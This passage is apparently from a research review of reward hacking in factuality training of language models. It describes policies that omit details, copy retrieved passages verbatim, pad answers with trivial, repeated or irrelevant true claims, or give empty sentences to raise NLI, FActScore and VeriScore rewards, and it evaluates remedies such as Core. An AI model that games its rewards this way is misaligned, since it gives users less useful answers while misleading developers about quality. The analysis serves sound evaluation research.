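where P is the NLI model's probability that the article entails the entire summary. The second term is the KL penalty, and α sets its weight. The logarithm makes a doubtful detail expensive. If a detail lowers P from 0.9 to 0.1, log P falls by 2.2, whereas raising P from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.1.

Roit and colleagues started from T5 models with 220 million (Base), 770 million (Large) and 11 billion (XXL) parameters, after ordinary training on XSum. The NLI model was also a T5 with 11 billion parameters. For XXL, they did 24 runs, combining values of α from 0.1 to 0.8 with three sampling temperatures, which control how varied the policy's outputs are. Lower values of α gave more entailment, shorter summaries, more word overlap with the article and less resemblance to the reference summary. Higher temperatures also increased entailment.

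They examined two settings closely, α = 0.2 with a temperature of 0.3 and α = 0.1 with a temperature of 1. Three people read each summary of 100 articles and answered yes-or-no questions about it. Attribution asks whether everything in the summary has support in the article, and salience whether the summary captures a main idea. The results for XXL were as follows:

| | Before | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
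|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the NLI model accepts (%) | 63.9 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| Attribution, human (%) | 27.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Salience, human (%) | 61.6 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Conciseness, human (%) | 35.0 | 45.3 | 61.0 |
| Average length (words) | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Copying hardly increased. At α = 0.1, word overlap was 0.75 and density was 0.98. The two would be equal if every shared run were a single word, so a gap this small means that most runs were only a word or two long. This is probably because the starting model had learned from summaries that seldom repeat the article's wording. Long copied passages were therefore improbable under π₀, and the KL penalty discouraged them.

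Summaries also came to pass the NLI check by leaving out detail. To see what training had changed, Roit and colleagues compared summaries from successive checkpoints of the α = 0.2 policy and collected 60 cases in which the NLI model's verdict on an article's summary changed, usually from "not entailed" to "entailed". The most common change, found in 27 cases, was a dropped detail. One early summary said two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death, while the later one said only that they had been arrested. In 13 cases a broader description replaced a specific one, as when astronauts who had "landed in Florida" instead "returned to Earth". The main claim changed in 16 cases and one detail replaced another in 8, with some cases counted more than once. Dropping or broadening a detail weakens a claim, and a text that entails a claim always entails its weaker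 versions.

Readers were better off with the shorter summaries by Roit and colleagues' measures, as attribution doubled and salience rose by 16 points. Using the same NLI model to filter unsupported summaries out of the training data was much less effective, with an attribution of only 31.3%. Brevity is unusually helpful on XSum, because many of the details that the starting model included were wrong. Raters found full support for only 23.6% of the dataset's human-written reference summaries.

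However, the questions could not detect every omission. A summary could pass the salience question as long as it kept a main idea, and the conciseness question penalized any detail outside the main idea. A summary that lost a correct but secondary fact could therefore score as well as before or better. The ratings are good evidence that the summaries kept the main point, but little evidence that they kept other details.

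### How much the checker overlooked

After training, the NLI model accepted 94.7% of the summaries while human raters approved 56.6%. The gap was 37 points before training and 38 afterwards, so most of the rise in reward corresponded to an improvement that people could see.

The checker had nevertheless become much less useful. Even if it accepted every summary that people approved, it must also have accepted about half of the rejected summaries before training and almost nine in ten after it. The policy had removed most of the errors that the checker could detect, so further training would have had little left to correct. The raters were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation, but the errors were real. By majority vote they rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from the α = 0.1 policy, and 28 of these contained small additions such as names, numbers and places. One gave a man a job title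 that the article never mentions. Roit and colleagues suspect that the NLI model accepts such additions because it learned them in its own training. If so, it is measuring factuality when the task calls for faithfulness.

Model size also affected summary length. With α = 0.2, the Large and XXL models changed the length of their summaries only slightly, but the Base model collapsed and wrote summaries half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A larger policy may be better able to satisfy the reward and still summarize well, and a larger starting model may assign lower probabilities to uninformative summaries, which makes the KL penalty more effective. The Base model didn't collapse in every run, though. In another, with α = 0.1 and a temperature of 0.3, its summaries averaged 17.7 words, down from 20.5.

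Omission appears in the logs as shorter responses, or fewer claims per response, while the reward rises. Later factuality training has produced answers as short as one word. Length alone doesn't show whether the policy is dropping errors or facts. The developer can find out by comparing summaries of the same article at successive checkpoints, particularly if they extract the claims that have disappeared and check whether the article supports them.

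### Copying in retrieval and citation training

XSum models start out with little tendency to copy, but quoting is natural for a general assistant that answers from retrieved passages. Pham and colleagues found that, before any factuality training, Qwen3.5-9B took 39% of its words from the passages in verbatim runs of at least five words. They call this percentage the copy share.

Their reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. Let ρ be the share of sentences that are mostly copied, s_c the support rate of these sentences and s_a the support rate of those the model writes itself. Then the reward is

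R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, the checker supported 95.8% of the copied sentences and 84.7% of the others. A model could thus raise its expected reward from 0.85 with no copying to 0.90 by copying half its sentences, or to 0.96 by copying all of them, without getting any better at writing accurate sentences.

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. In the table, a vacuous sentence is one that the checker would accept given only the question, and exact match is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response.

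| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

Plain GRPO produced both exploits at once. Answers shrank to a fifth of their length, and 81% of them contained no sentence that the model had written itself. Length collapsed within the first quarter of the run and the copy share passed 70% by the middle, but the reward was high throughout.

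Neither penalty solved the problem. With the KL penalty, the model copied as much as before, but its answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. The penalty on copying cut the copy share to 12% but made the model decline most questions. Models don't always learn to copy first. Plain GRPO taught Llama-3.1-8B to answer with sentences such as "A song was released", which resemble the fixed phrases used to attack metrics. The model earned a reward of 99.8 with an exact match of 0.5.

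A stronger KL penalty would not have removed the incentive. In theory, the best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/β) and rescales, where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. At the β of 0.04 that Pham and colleagues used, the probability of an answer with a reward of 1.0 is multiplied by about 12 times as much as that of an answer with a reward of 0.9. Raising β reduces that ratio, but it limits genuine improvement just as much.

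GRPO also barely distinguishes copied sentences from well-supported original ones, because it gives every word of an answer the same credit. A copied sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the rest of the answer. In the untrained models' answers, GRPO would have raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the well-supported original ones, counting only sentences whose probability it would have changed.

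Rewards for accurate citation create a similar incentive. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research reports that cite snippets of web pages and papers. For each claim, a language model judges whether the cited snippets support it (r = 1, 0.5 or 0) and whether they are relevant (p = 1 or 0). The average of 2rp/(r + p) over all claims makes up 60% of the citation reward, and the share of citations that point to a snippet the model retrieved makes up the other 40%. A claim that copies a snippet word for word and cites it gets full marks on every part. A claim that needs no citation and has none also scores 1 in the average, so obvious statements do well too.

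Shao and colleagues name verbatim copying as a form of reward hacking. To counter it, a language model compares the policy's responses to each question during training and writes new grading criteria, including negative ones for problems it finds, such as copying. They also used the citation reward only for the first 650 steps of the main run. When they compared two branches of one run, the branch without this reward performed about as well as the branch with it, so the reward may not have been worth its risks.

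Pham and colleagues' method, Authored-Sentence Credit, changes the reward so that a sentence earns credit only if it is mostly in the model's own words, isn't vacuous and is supported by the passages. The training algorithm then compares each sentence with all the sentences sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from good sentences around it. Averaged over five test sets, Qwen3.5-9B's copy share fell from 28% to 22%, and the number of supported sentences in its own words rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer. A separate judge model rejected 2.9% of Qwen's own sentences, down from 4.7%.

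Across all four models in the study, the new method ended with a lower original faithfulness reward than GRPO with a KL penalty, 90.6 against 92.7. Yet two judge models rated its answers about equal to the untrained model's, with win rates of 51% and 49%, while GRPO with the penalty won only about 44% of its comparisons. The method's copy test detects only matching words, so a sentence that changes every fifth word of its source counts as original. Even so, Pham and colleagues found fewer near-copies than before training in 17 of 20 combinations of model and test set. Exact quotation may be preferable in some applications, such as legal search, and an ordinary faithfulness reward already encourages it.

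## Obvious and repeated claims

A model that answers from memory has no passage to copy, but it can still fill its answer with claims that are almost certain to be true. Each such claim raises the factual precision of any text that contains a mistake. Claim-level metrics can also count the same fact many times because of how they extract claims.

### How one fact becomes several claims

FActScore uses a language model to extract claims from a text one sentence at a time. The model isn't given the claims it extracted from earlier sentences, so it can't leave out repeats. A single sentence can also produce a series of ever weaker claims. According to Jiang and colleagues, FActScore encourages this because its designers wanted the smallest possible units.

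Jiang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two sentences about the French footballer Adil Rami. In one, he is a professional football player, and in the other, he is a centre-forward who is part of a football squad. FActScore's method turns these into nine claims, including "Adil Rami is a football player" three times and "Adil Rami plays football" twice. Eight of the nine are true, for a precision of 0.89. The only false claim, that he is a centre-forward, is also the most informative.

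Obvious and repeated claims also appear in ordinary text. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote a passage about North Sentinel Island that yielded 80 claims. Four of these are that the Sentinelese are a people or a group of people, and a few, such as "Despite the challenges", aren't claims. A user can also prompt a model to produce such text on purpose. ChatGPT's factual precision was 81.5% when Jiang and colleagues asked it for a biography of Rami, and 100% when they asked it to repeat something obviously true about him in different words.

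### Training models to state the obvious

To test how far this could go, Jiang and colleagues trained two models to write bad biographies. They selected 1,024 people with Wikipedia pages, balanced by fame and region, and kept about a tenth of them for testing. For each of two bad styles, they wrote five examples by hand and prompted Mistral to imitate them. They then fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, on these imitations. Afterward, both models wrote in the bad style when given an ordinary request for a biography.

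The uninformative style consists of sentences like "Toyoko Tokiwa has weight" and "Song Kang won't live forever". The repetitive style rewords one safe fact, for instance by stating in twenty ways that Kalki Koechlin is Indian. It also includes listing alternatives for an uncertain fact, since one of them may be right.

Mistral's FActScore was 54.0% for normal biographies, 78.0% for repetitive ones and 83.0% for uninformative ones. GPT-2, a weaker model, scored 82.2% with uninformative biographies, 28 points above Mistral's normal ones, even though they contained almost nothing of substance. GPT-2 scored only 35.4% in the repetitive style, which requires a model to produce a true fact about the person before repeating it.

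A second experiment started from Mistral's normal biographies. Jiang and colleagues extracted the supported claims, had GPT-3.5 make each one false with a probability of one half, and had GPT-4o merge the results into a readable text. This lowered the FActScore from 54.0% to 47.7%. The drop is small probably because the new texts left out the claims that had been unsupported from the start. They then appended sentences from the fine-tuned Mistral models:

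| Sentences added | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative (%) | 47.7 | 50.4 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 57.0 |
| Repetitive (%) | 47.7 | 50.3 | 52.0 | 53.8 | 55.3 | 56.2 |

Adding six uninformative sentences or eight repetitive ones to the corrupted biographies raised their scores above those of the clean ones. The number needed depends on the text's initial precision, because each addition helps less when precision is already high. On entertainment topics, where clean texts scored 81.5% and corrupted ones 72.4%, it took 50 uninformative sentences.

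VeriScore was less affected. On geographical topics, Mistral's normal texts scored 78.7%, its repetitive ones 78.9% and its uninformative ones 67.4%, so neither style raised the score much. VeriScore checks only claims about specific events and states, which probably removes many of the emptiest sentences, though 67.4% is still high for text with so little information.

### How Core selects claims

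Jiang and colleagues' remedy, Core, is a filter between the extraction of claims and their verification. It works with any claim extractor.

It starts from a list of *bleached claims*, statements very likely to be true of any subject of a given kind. For biographies, the list has nine templates, including "[name] is a person", "[name] breathes", "[name] is famous" and "somebody knows [name]". A developer can write the list by hand or ask a language model for one.

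Core then gives each extracted claim c a weight that measures how surprising it is to someone who knows only the bleached claims H:

w(c) = −log P(c | H).

This is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf with the bleached claims as background knowledge. Word counts would give poor estimates of P because people rarely write down the obvious, so Jiang and colleagues trained an NLI model to return a probability rather than the usual label. Since such models work best on short texts, Core tests c against one bleached claim at a time and keeps the lowest weight. A second, ordinary NLI model checks whether any bleached claim entails c, and if one does, Core sets the weight to zero. Core then subtracts a small amount ε from every weight, which puts the entailed claims just below zero.

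The selection itself is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers. Let xᵢ be 1 if Core selects claim i and 0 if it doesn't. Core chooses the values that maximise

Σ wᵢxᵢ, subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or claim j entails claim i.

The constraint prevents Core from selecting two claims if one entails the other. Paraphrases entail each other, so Core selects at most one of them. Another constraint requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from their source sentences, to guard against claims that the extractor made up. The verifier then checks the selected claims, and the score is the share that are supported.

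This example uses four claims from a text about the Tarn Island ferry, with "it is a ferry" and "it carries passengers" as the bleached claims. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Claim | P(c \| H) | Weight | Supported | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The ferry carries passengers | entailed | 0 − ε | yes | no |
| B. It stopped running on 3 March | 0.002 | 6.2 − ε | yes | yes |
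| C. It stopped running in March | 0.02 | 3.9 − ε | yes | no |
| D. Repairs will take six months | 0.01 | 4.6 − ε | no | yes |

Without Core, the precision is 3/4. Core removes A because its weight is negative. B entails C, so Core can keep only one of them. Ignoring ε, B and D have a total weight of 10.8, while C and D have 8.5. Core therefore selects B and D, and the precision falls to 1/2.

When one claim entails another, Core keeps the more specific one. It gives less probable claims more weight, and a claim can't be more probable than one it entails, so the most specific claim in a chain has the highest weight if the probabilities are accurate. Jiang and colleagues describe a text that calls Michael Collins the Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969. If all claims had equal weight, Core might keep only "Michael Collins was a pilot".

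The weights also determine whether Core selects a whole statement or its parts when the extractor returns both. A model that doesn't know how a coin landed could write that it landed heads and that it landed tails, and one of the two claims would be true. If the extractor also returns the combined claim "it landed heads and tails", Core selects that one, because its near-zero probability gives it more weight than the other two together, and the score is 0. For two independent facts, however, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the parts, so the whole has about the same weight as the parts together. Small errors in the probability estimates then determine whether a half-correct sentence scores 0 or 1/2.

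### Scores with and without Core

In the table, each cell gives the factual precision in percent without Core and then with it.

| Topic and metric | Mistral, normal | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 | 82.2 → 0.68 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 | 70.3 → 0.35 |
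| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 75.8 → 1.68 |
| Geography, VeriScore | 78.7 → 76.9 | 67.4 → 5.1 | 78.9 → 12.7 | not tested |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.23 | 87.3 → 1.76 | 49.5 → 0.0 |

With Core, normal text scores highest in every row. The corrupted biographies also no longer overtake the clean ones. They score 41.0% before any additions and at most 43.1% afterward, compared with 49.6% for the clean texts.

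In medicine, the uninformative style gained Mistral almost nothing even without Core, and the repetitive style gained it four points. Core brought both styles close to zero, but it also lowered the score of normal answers by 12 points, far more than on any other topic. Some of the claims it removed from those answers may have been worth checking.

Removing repeats can't by itself explain why the repetitive texts score so low. Twenty paraphrases of one true fact reduce to a single claim, and if the verifier accepts it, S/T is 1/1. A length penalty may account for part of the drop. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, note that the original FActScore program lowers the score of responses with fewer than ten claims. Core may also tend to keep the paraphrase with the most unusual wording, which is more likely to be wrong. Core keeps padding from raising the score, but when it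 is combined with plain S/T, a model should still be able to get a perfect score by making only one specific, true claim.

### The limits of the filter

Core uses weights to choose which claims to keep, but each kept claim counts equally in the score. In the Adil Rami example, Core reduces the nine claims to four, three of which are that he is a professional, that he is a football player and that he belongs to a football squad. The precision is still 75%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core can select even a very uninformative claim if it doesn't conflict with another. A policy could therefore write many claims that are slightly more specific than the bleached ones and don't entail each other, such as "she went to school", "she has travelled" and "she has worked with other people". Such claims would count for less if the score were the weight of the supported claims divided by the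 total weight.

None of the gaming models were trained against Core. They were fine-tuned to imitate two fixed styles that Jiang and colleagues had designed to fool ordinary factual precision, so their low scores show only that Core catches those two styles. A policy trained for thousands of updates with Core in the reward might learn other exploits, and Jiang and colleagues write that Core may not stop every attack.

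Reinforcement learning would probably exploit errors in the NLI model. If the model fails to recognise two paraphrases as equivalent, both are kept, so training would favour wordings that cause this error. The opposite error removes real content. For example, a classifier that relies on word overlap would treat "the doctors visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctors" as duplicates. Jiang and colleagues tried three NLI models, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.98 or higher. That is reassuring for evaluation, but they compared the models on Mistral's normal output, and all three had been trained on largely the same datasets.

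The nine templates for bleached claims suit biographies and would not help against "the ferry carries passengers", so a training set with questions on every subject needs a suitable list for each. By default, the public code gives every claim the same weight, so it removes repeats but keeps "he is a person" unless another claim happens to entail it. The documentation shows how to switch on the bleached claims, but its example omits the commas between eight of the nine templates, and Python would join those eight into one string.

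Two later studies applied Core to ordinary model output, which wasn't written to game a metric. In one, *DnDScore* (2024), Core cut the average biography from 45.5 claims to 24.1 but lowered the FActScore only from 44.6% to 40.9%. Almost half the claims were redundant or trivial by Core's standards, but they had inflated the score only a little. The distortion becomes serious when such claims are generated deliberately or because training rewards them.

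Huang and colleagues tested Core on medical answers and were less satisfied. It removed 40% of the claims from one dataset, and in their view it did not distinguish valid claims from invalid ones. In three responses that two annotators examined in detail, Core had removed 9 of 28 valid claims and 4 of 11 invalid ones, including both redundant claims. The test is somewhat unfair because most of the invalid claims had faults that Core doesn't check for, such as a missing condition. The loss of valid claims matters more for training. On a second dataset, of short answers from Yahoo! users, Core raised the share of answers with no claims left to check from 10% to 27%. A reward based on Core would need a rule for such answers.

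Jiang and colleagues' check on natural text is also inconclusive. One annotator rated 40 Mistral texts for triviality and repetition. Texts from which Core had removed many claims scored 1.70 for triviality and 2.85 for repetition, compared with 1.50 and 2.80 for texts from which it had removed few.

Compute is a smaller concern. Core tests every claim against every other in both directions, so a response with 45 claims needs 1,980 tests, and a GRPO group of 64 such responses needs about 127,000. But the classifiers are small and can run in parallel with other steps.

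### Repetition and triviality in training rewards

A model can learn to repeat itself through reinforcement learning without seeing any examples of repetition. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques of other models' answers and rewarded it for matching the points in human critiques. Late in training, the responses became very long and the model repeated identical critiques. The reward rose while the accuracy of the model's final judgments fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques. The task differed from factuality training, but the scoring had the same weakness, because one good point could earn credit more than once.

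Some recent rewards penalise repetition. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), which trains small models to reason faithfully, penalises sentences that resemble earlier ones. Its simplest version compared each sentence with every earlier one, so ten near-identical sentences produced 45 matching pairs. In long texts, the penalty grew so fast that the reward became unstable. The final version checks for repeats only against certain anchor sentences. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026), which trains models to predict how an environment will change, penalises redundant or contradictory facts in the model's written description of the situation.

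A reward can also avoid crediting repeated claims by counting facts on a list instead of claims in the response. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of verified facts for each question and labels each fact as consistent with the response, contradicted by it or missing from it. Repeating a fact doesn't raise the count, so this part of the reward needs no entailment tests between claims to find repeats.

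Protection against trivial claims is rarer. The reward of Chen and colleagues has no term for how informative a claim is, and each supported claim raises its detail term, however obvious it is. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) charges a fixed price for every claim. If zₖ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, its reward is

Σ (zₖ − ε),

provided the response meets certain other conditions. Here ε is the price of a claim and has nothing to do with Core's ε. A claim with probability p of being correct adds p − ε on average. A truism adds almost 1 − ε, more than any claim the model is unsure of, so the price discourages wild guesses but not padding.

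Multiplying each term by Core's weight would leave truisms with almost no reward, but it would also over-reward surprising, unimportant details such as the ferry's hull number. *MAD-Fact* (2025), an evaluation method, uses almost the opposite weighting. It collects answers to the same question from several strong models and gives the most weight to the facts that appear in most of them. This favours what a reader probably needs but protects less against obvious statements, which may well appear in several answers.

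Among methods used inside a training reward, the most similar to Core is the test for vacuous sentences in Pham and colleagues' Authored-Sentence Credit. It withholds credit from any sentence that the checker would accept given only the question. The question thus serves as a bleached claim that fits each prompt automatically, and the test needs no extra model. Ordinary GRPO has no such test, and in the untrained models' answers it would have raised the probability of 58.8% of the vacuous sentences whose probability it changed.

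Pham and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B without this test. Averaged over five test sets, 19.1% of its sentences were vacuous, compared with 13.3% for the full method and 27.9% before training. On one set of questions not seen in training, 7.5% of the sentences in the model's own words were wrong, compared with 3.7% for the full method, but on two other sets the error rate was slightly lower without the test. Only one run left out the test, but the comparison suggests that the test accounts for a good part of the improvement. The method does not check for repetition, so a model could still earn credit for each new wording of the same supported fact.

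## True claims that do not answer the question

A filter for obvious and repeated claims would still accept a specific, surprising fact about the wrong subject. In an early experiment with online reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that he is an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high factual precision and a high detail level but contained only one fact about Wildes.

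Song and colleagues hadn't seen models fill answers with true but irrelevant facts when they designed VeriScore. This behavior appeared once VeriScore became a training reward, and it can raise the score when a model has little reliable information about the subject. Suppose the model can offer ten details about Wildes, each with a 40% chance of being supported. Its expected precision is 0.40, with four supported claims. If it instead gives his profession and 20 facts about immigration law, each with a 95% chance of being supported, its expected precision is 0.95, with about 20 supported claims. Leaving out the doubtful details would also raise precision, but it wouldn't raise the detail level as the filler does.

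### A reward with three terms

Chen and colleagues designed a reward to prevent both short answers and irrelevant ones. For an answer with S supported claims out of T, it is

S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · J.

The first term is the smoothed precision. The logarithmic term rewards detail, with each further claim adding less than the one before. J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control the influence of detail and the judge's verdict, respectively. A response gets −1 if it doesn't follow the required format, which puts reasoning before the answer.

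The judge is the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is prompted to write its own answer to the question, compare the two and name the better one. Its verdict need not focus on factuality and should not be influenced by length. Leaving facts to VeriScore is sensible, since a model of this size has no evidence to check them against.

Chen and colleagues had Llama 4 write 7,000 training prompts modelled on real user requests and on fact-seeking questions. The starting model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned it on the answer to each prompt with the highest factual precision. They then trained it on the other 4,000 with a variant of GRPO, using four answers per group and subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

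The evaluation covered six benchmarks:

- LongFact, 250 questions about particular things or concepts that call for several paragraphs
- FAVA, 141 information-seeking questions
- AlpacaFact, 241 fact-seeking instructions from users
- Biography, 183 requests for a person's biography
- FactBench-Hard, 532 difficult prompts from real conversations with chatbots
- Factory-Hard, difficult prompts that people had checked by hand

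During training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model extracted and verified the claims. For the evaluation, Chen and colleagues switched to VeriScore's original extractor and verifier, and used GPT-4o as the judge, so a model that had only learned the quirks of the training checkers would have had less advantage. But VeriScore still didn't check relevance, so only the judge could detect filler.

### What each term did

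The table shows averages over the six benchmarks. Each model is compared against the starting model, so the starting model's own win rate is 50% by definition.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
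| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, heavy detail weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Training with only the precision term improved every factuality measure. Unsupported claims fell by more than half, and supported claims rose by more than a quarter. But GPT-4o preferred the starting model's answers more often than not. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that some of the facts were less relevant to the question.

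Adding the detail term raised precision by another 4.8 points, although this term does not reward precision. Compared with the precision-only model, the answers had 8.3 more supported claims on average and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. A model that gets about 30% of its claims wrong is unlikely to add so few unsupported claims if the new claims are the same kind as before. Chen and colleagues inspected the answers and found more general statements, which were correct but less relevant. Of the six models, this one had the highest precision but the lowest win rate with the judge, so a developer who chose between the runs by precision would have picked it.

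Replacing the detail term with the judge raised the win rate to 54.4%. Precision was 1.6 points lower than when rewarding precision alone, and there was one fewer supported claim per answer. Most of the gain over the starting model remained, so it can't have depended on the answers becoming less attractive to the judge.

Combining all three terms gave 32.8 supported claims and a win rate of 51.8%. With the heavier detail weight, the model made 88% more supported claims than the starting model, but its win rate fell to 45.7%. Chen and colleagues consider both settings with win rates above 50% reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how much extra information a developer wants.

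A heavier weight on detail brings filler back because the model then needs less of it to outweigh the judge's verdict. At μ = 0.1, an answer that loses the judge's comparison misses a bonus of 0.1. Suppose 30 of the answer's 40 claims are supported. Without a detail term, the model would have to add 25 safe but irrelevant claims to make up for the lost bonus. It would need 23 with λ = 0.01 and only 14 with λ = 0.1 (using natural logarithms).

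The averages call for some caution. The model trained with both precision and the judge had a win rate of 65.2% on LongFact and 59.8% on Biography, but between 47.1% and 52.8% on the other four benchmarks. The ablation gives one figure per setting with no margin of error, so the difference between 54.4% and 51.8% may be chance. There are also no human ratings, because of their cost.

Filler may also arise in offline training. Chen and colleagues trained a DPO model on pairs in which the preferred answer had higher factual precision, and kept the two answers' lengths within 10% of each other so that the model wouldn't learn to be brief. Its precision was 67.8% with 25.7 supported claims, close to the GRPO models, but its win rate was only 37.8%. A model that can't gain by writing less could instead replace risky claims with safe ones, though the win rate alone isn't enough to confirm that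 this was the cause.

### Why detail rose without a detail term

Chen and colleagues warn that optimizing precision leads to shorter, less detailed answers, but their precision-only model made more supported claims than the starting model. Some detail was lost before reinforcement learning began, when fine-tuning on the most precise answers cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. GRPO then raised it to 30.0.

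Smoothing is one reason for the rise, because it gives the longer of two equally precise answers a higher score. A long list of safe claims scores highest under this term, and general statements are the easiest way to lengthen the list.

At the lengths these models wrote, though, smoothing made little difference to the value of an added claim. The fine-tuned model's answers had roughly 30 claims, of which about 17 were supported. Adding ten safe claims raises plain precision from 0.57 to 0.68 and smoothed precision from 0.55 to 0.66, because the mistakes already in the answer become a smaller share of its claims.

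Smoothing has a larger effect on the alternative of shortening the answer. Five safe claims alone score 0.83 instead of 1.00. That is still higher than 0.66, so smoothing can't fully explain why the answers didn't shrink. The fine-tuning data probably also helped keep them long. The prompt behind it asked for as many specific details and examples as possible, so a group of four sampled answers would rarely have included one with only five claims for GRPO to reinforce.

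### The same trade on other models

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the only reward. The share of wrong claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to general instructions, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost only 3.3 points on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues write that a model can exploit VeriScore by adding irrelevant facts or by making broad, trivially true statements.

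To reduce the noise from failed searches, Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried a more lenient version, in which a claim counted in the model's favor unless the evidence contradicted it. The model again produced correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

The improvement in factuality is no more consistent than the damage. *Only Say What You Know* reports that reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward raised average F1 from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it by about half a point for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

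A judge can't replace the factuality checker. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B only for a judge's rating of overall quality, the share of wrong claims rose to 65.4%. In one of their examples, correcting the factual error in an answer raised the judge's rating by just 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

### What a preference judge adds

A claim-level checker checks each claim separately, whereas a judge compares the whole answer with the question, so it can detect that an answer about Leon Wildes is mostly about immigration law. Several other projects have added a similar signal. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* combines its factuality reward with a penalty for excessive length and a score from a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people like. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) uses a preference model to compare each answer with a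 fixed anchor answer, and adds a positive reward if the new answer wins and a negative one if it loses. The paper's stated reason is that a concise answer can be correct but contain too little information to be useful.

However, the verdict is only yes or no. If all four answers in a GRPO group win, or all four lose, J is the same for each and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average. The claim counts then determine which answer becomes more likely. Filler also doesn't lower J as long as the answer still wins.

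Chen and colleagues print an example of this from the model trained with the judge. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the starting model invents many dates, numbers and names. The trained model avoids most of that, but its answer gives the founding year and the address twice each and includes the claim that the hospital has adapted to the needs of the city. A reader would probably still prefer this answer to one full of inventions. The judge term can't train the model to drop the padding unless the padding changes the judge's verdict.

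*Think Through Uncertainty* makes relevance a condition instead of a bonus, because a model might otherwise raise its reward by writing correct but irrelevant statements. A small Llama model scores each response for relevance, and a response below the threshold gets −1 however many correct claims it contains. Above the threshold, each correct claim still raises the reward, whether or not the reader needs it. Relevance improved markedly after a training stage with this condition, but the same Llama model scored relevance in both training and evaluation, so the improvement may partly reflect that model's scoring biases.

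### The judge's own biases

A judge's own preferences also affect the reward, and a policy can learn to satisfy them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. They then compared the choices of reward models and language-model judges with the majority vote of three people. They define a vague answer as one that makes many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. Such claims resemble the general statements that the detail term encouraged.

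The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness. The language-model judges, which included GPT-4o, deviated most from human preferences on length and vagueness. A preference judge may therefore favor some of the filler it is supposed to discourage. GPT-4o did mark down the most padded answers in the ablation, but human readers might have marked them down further.

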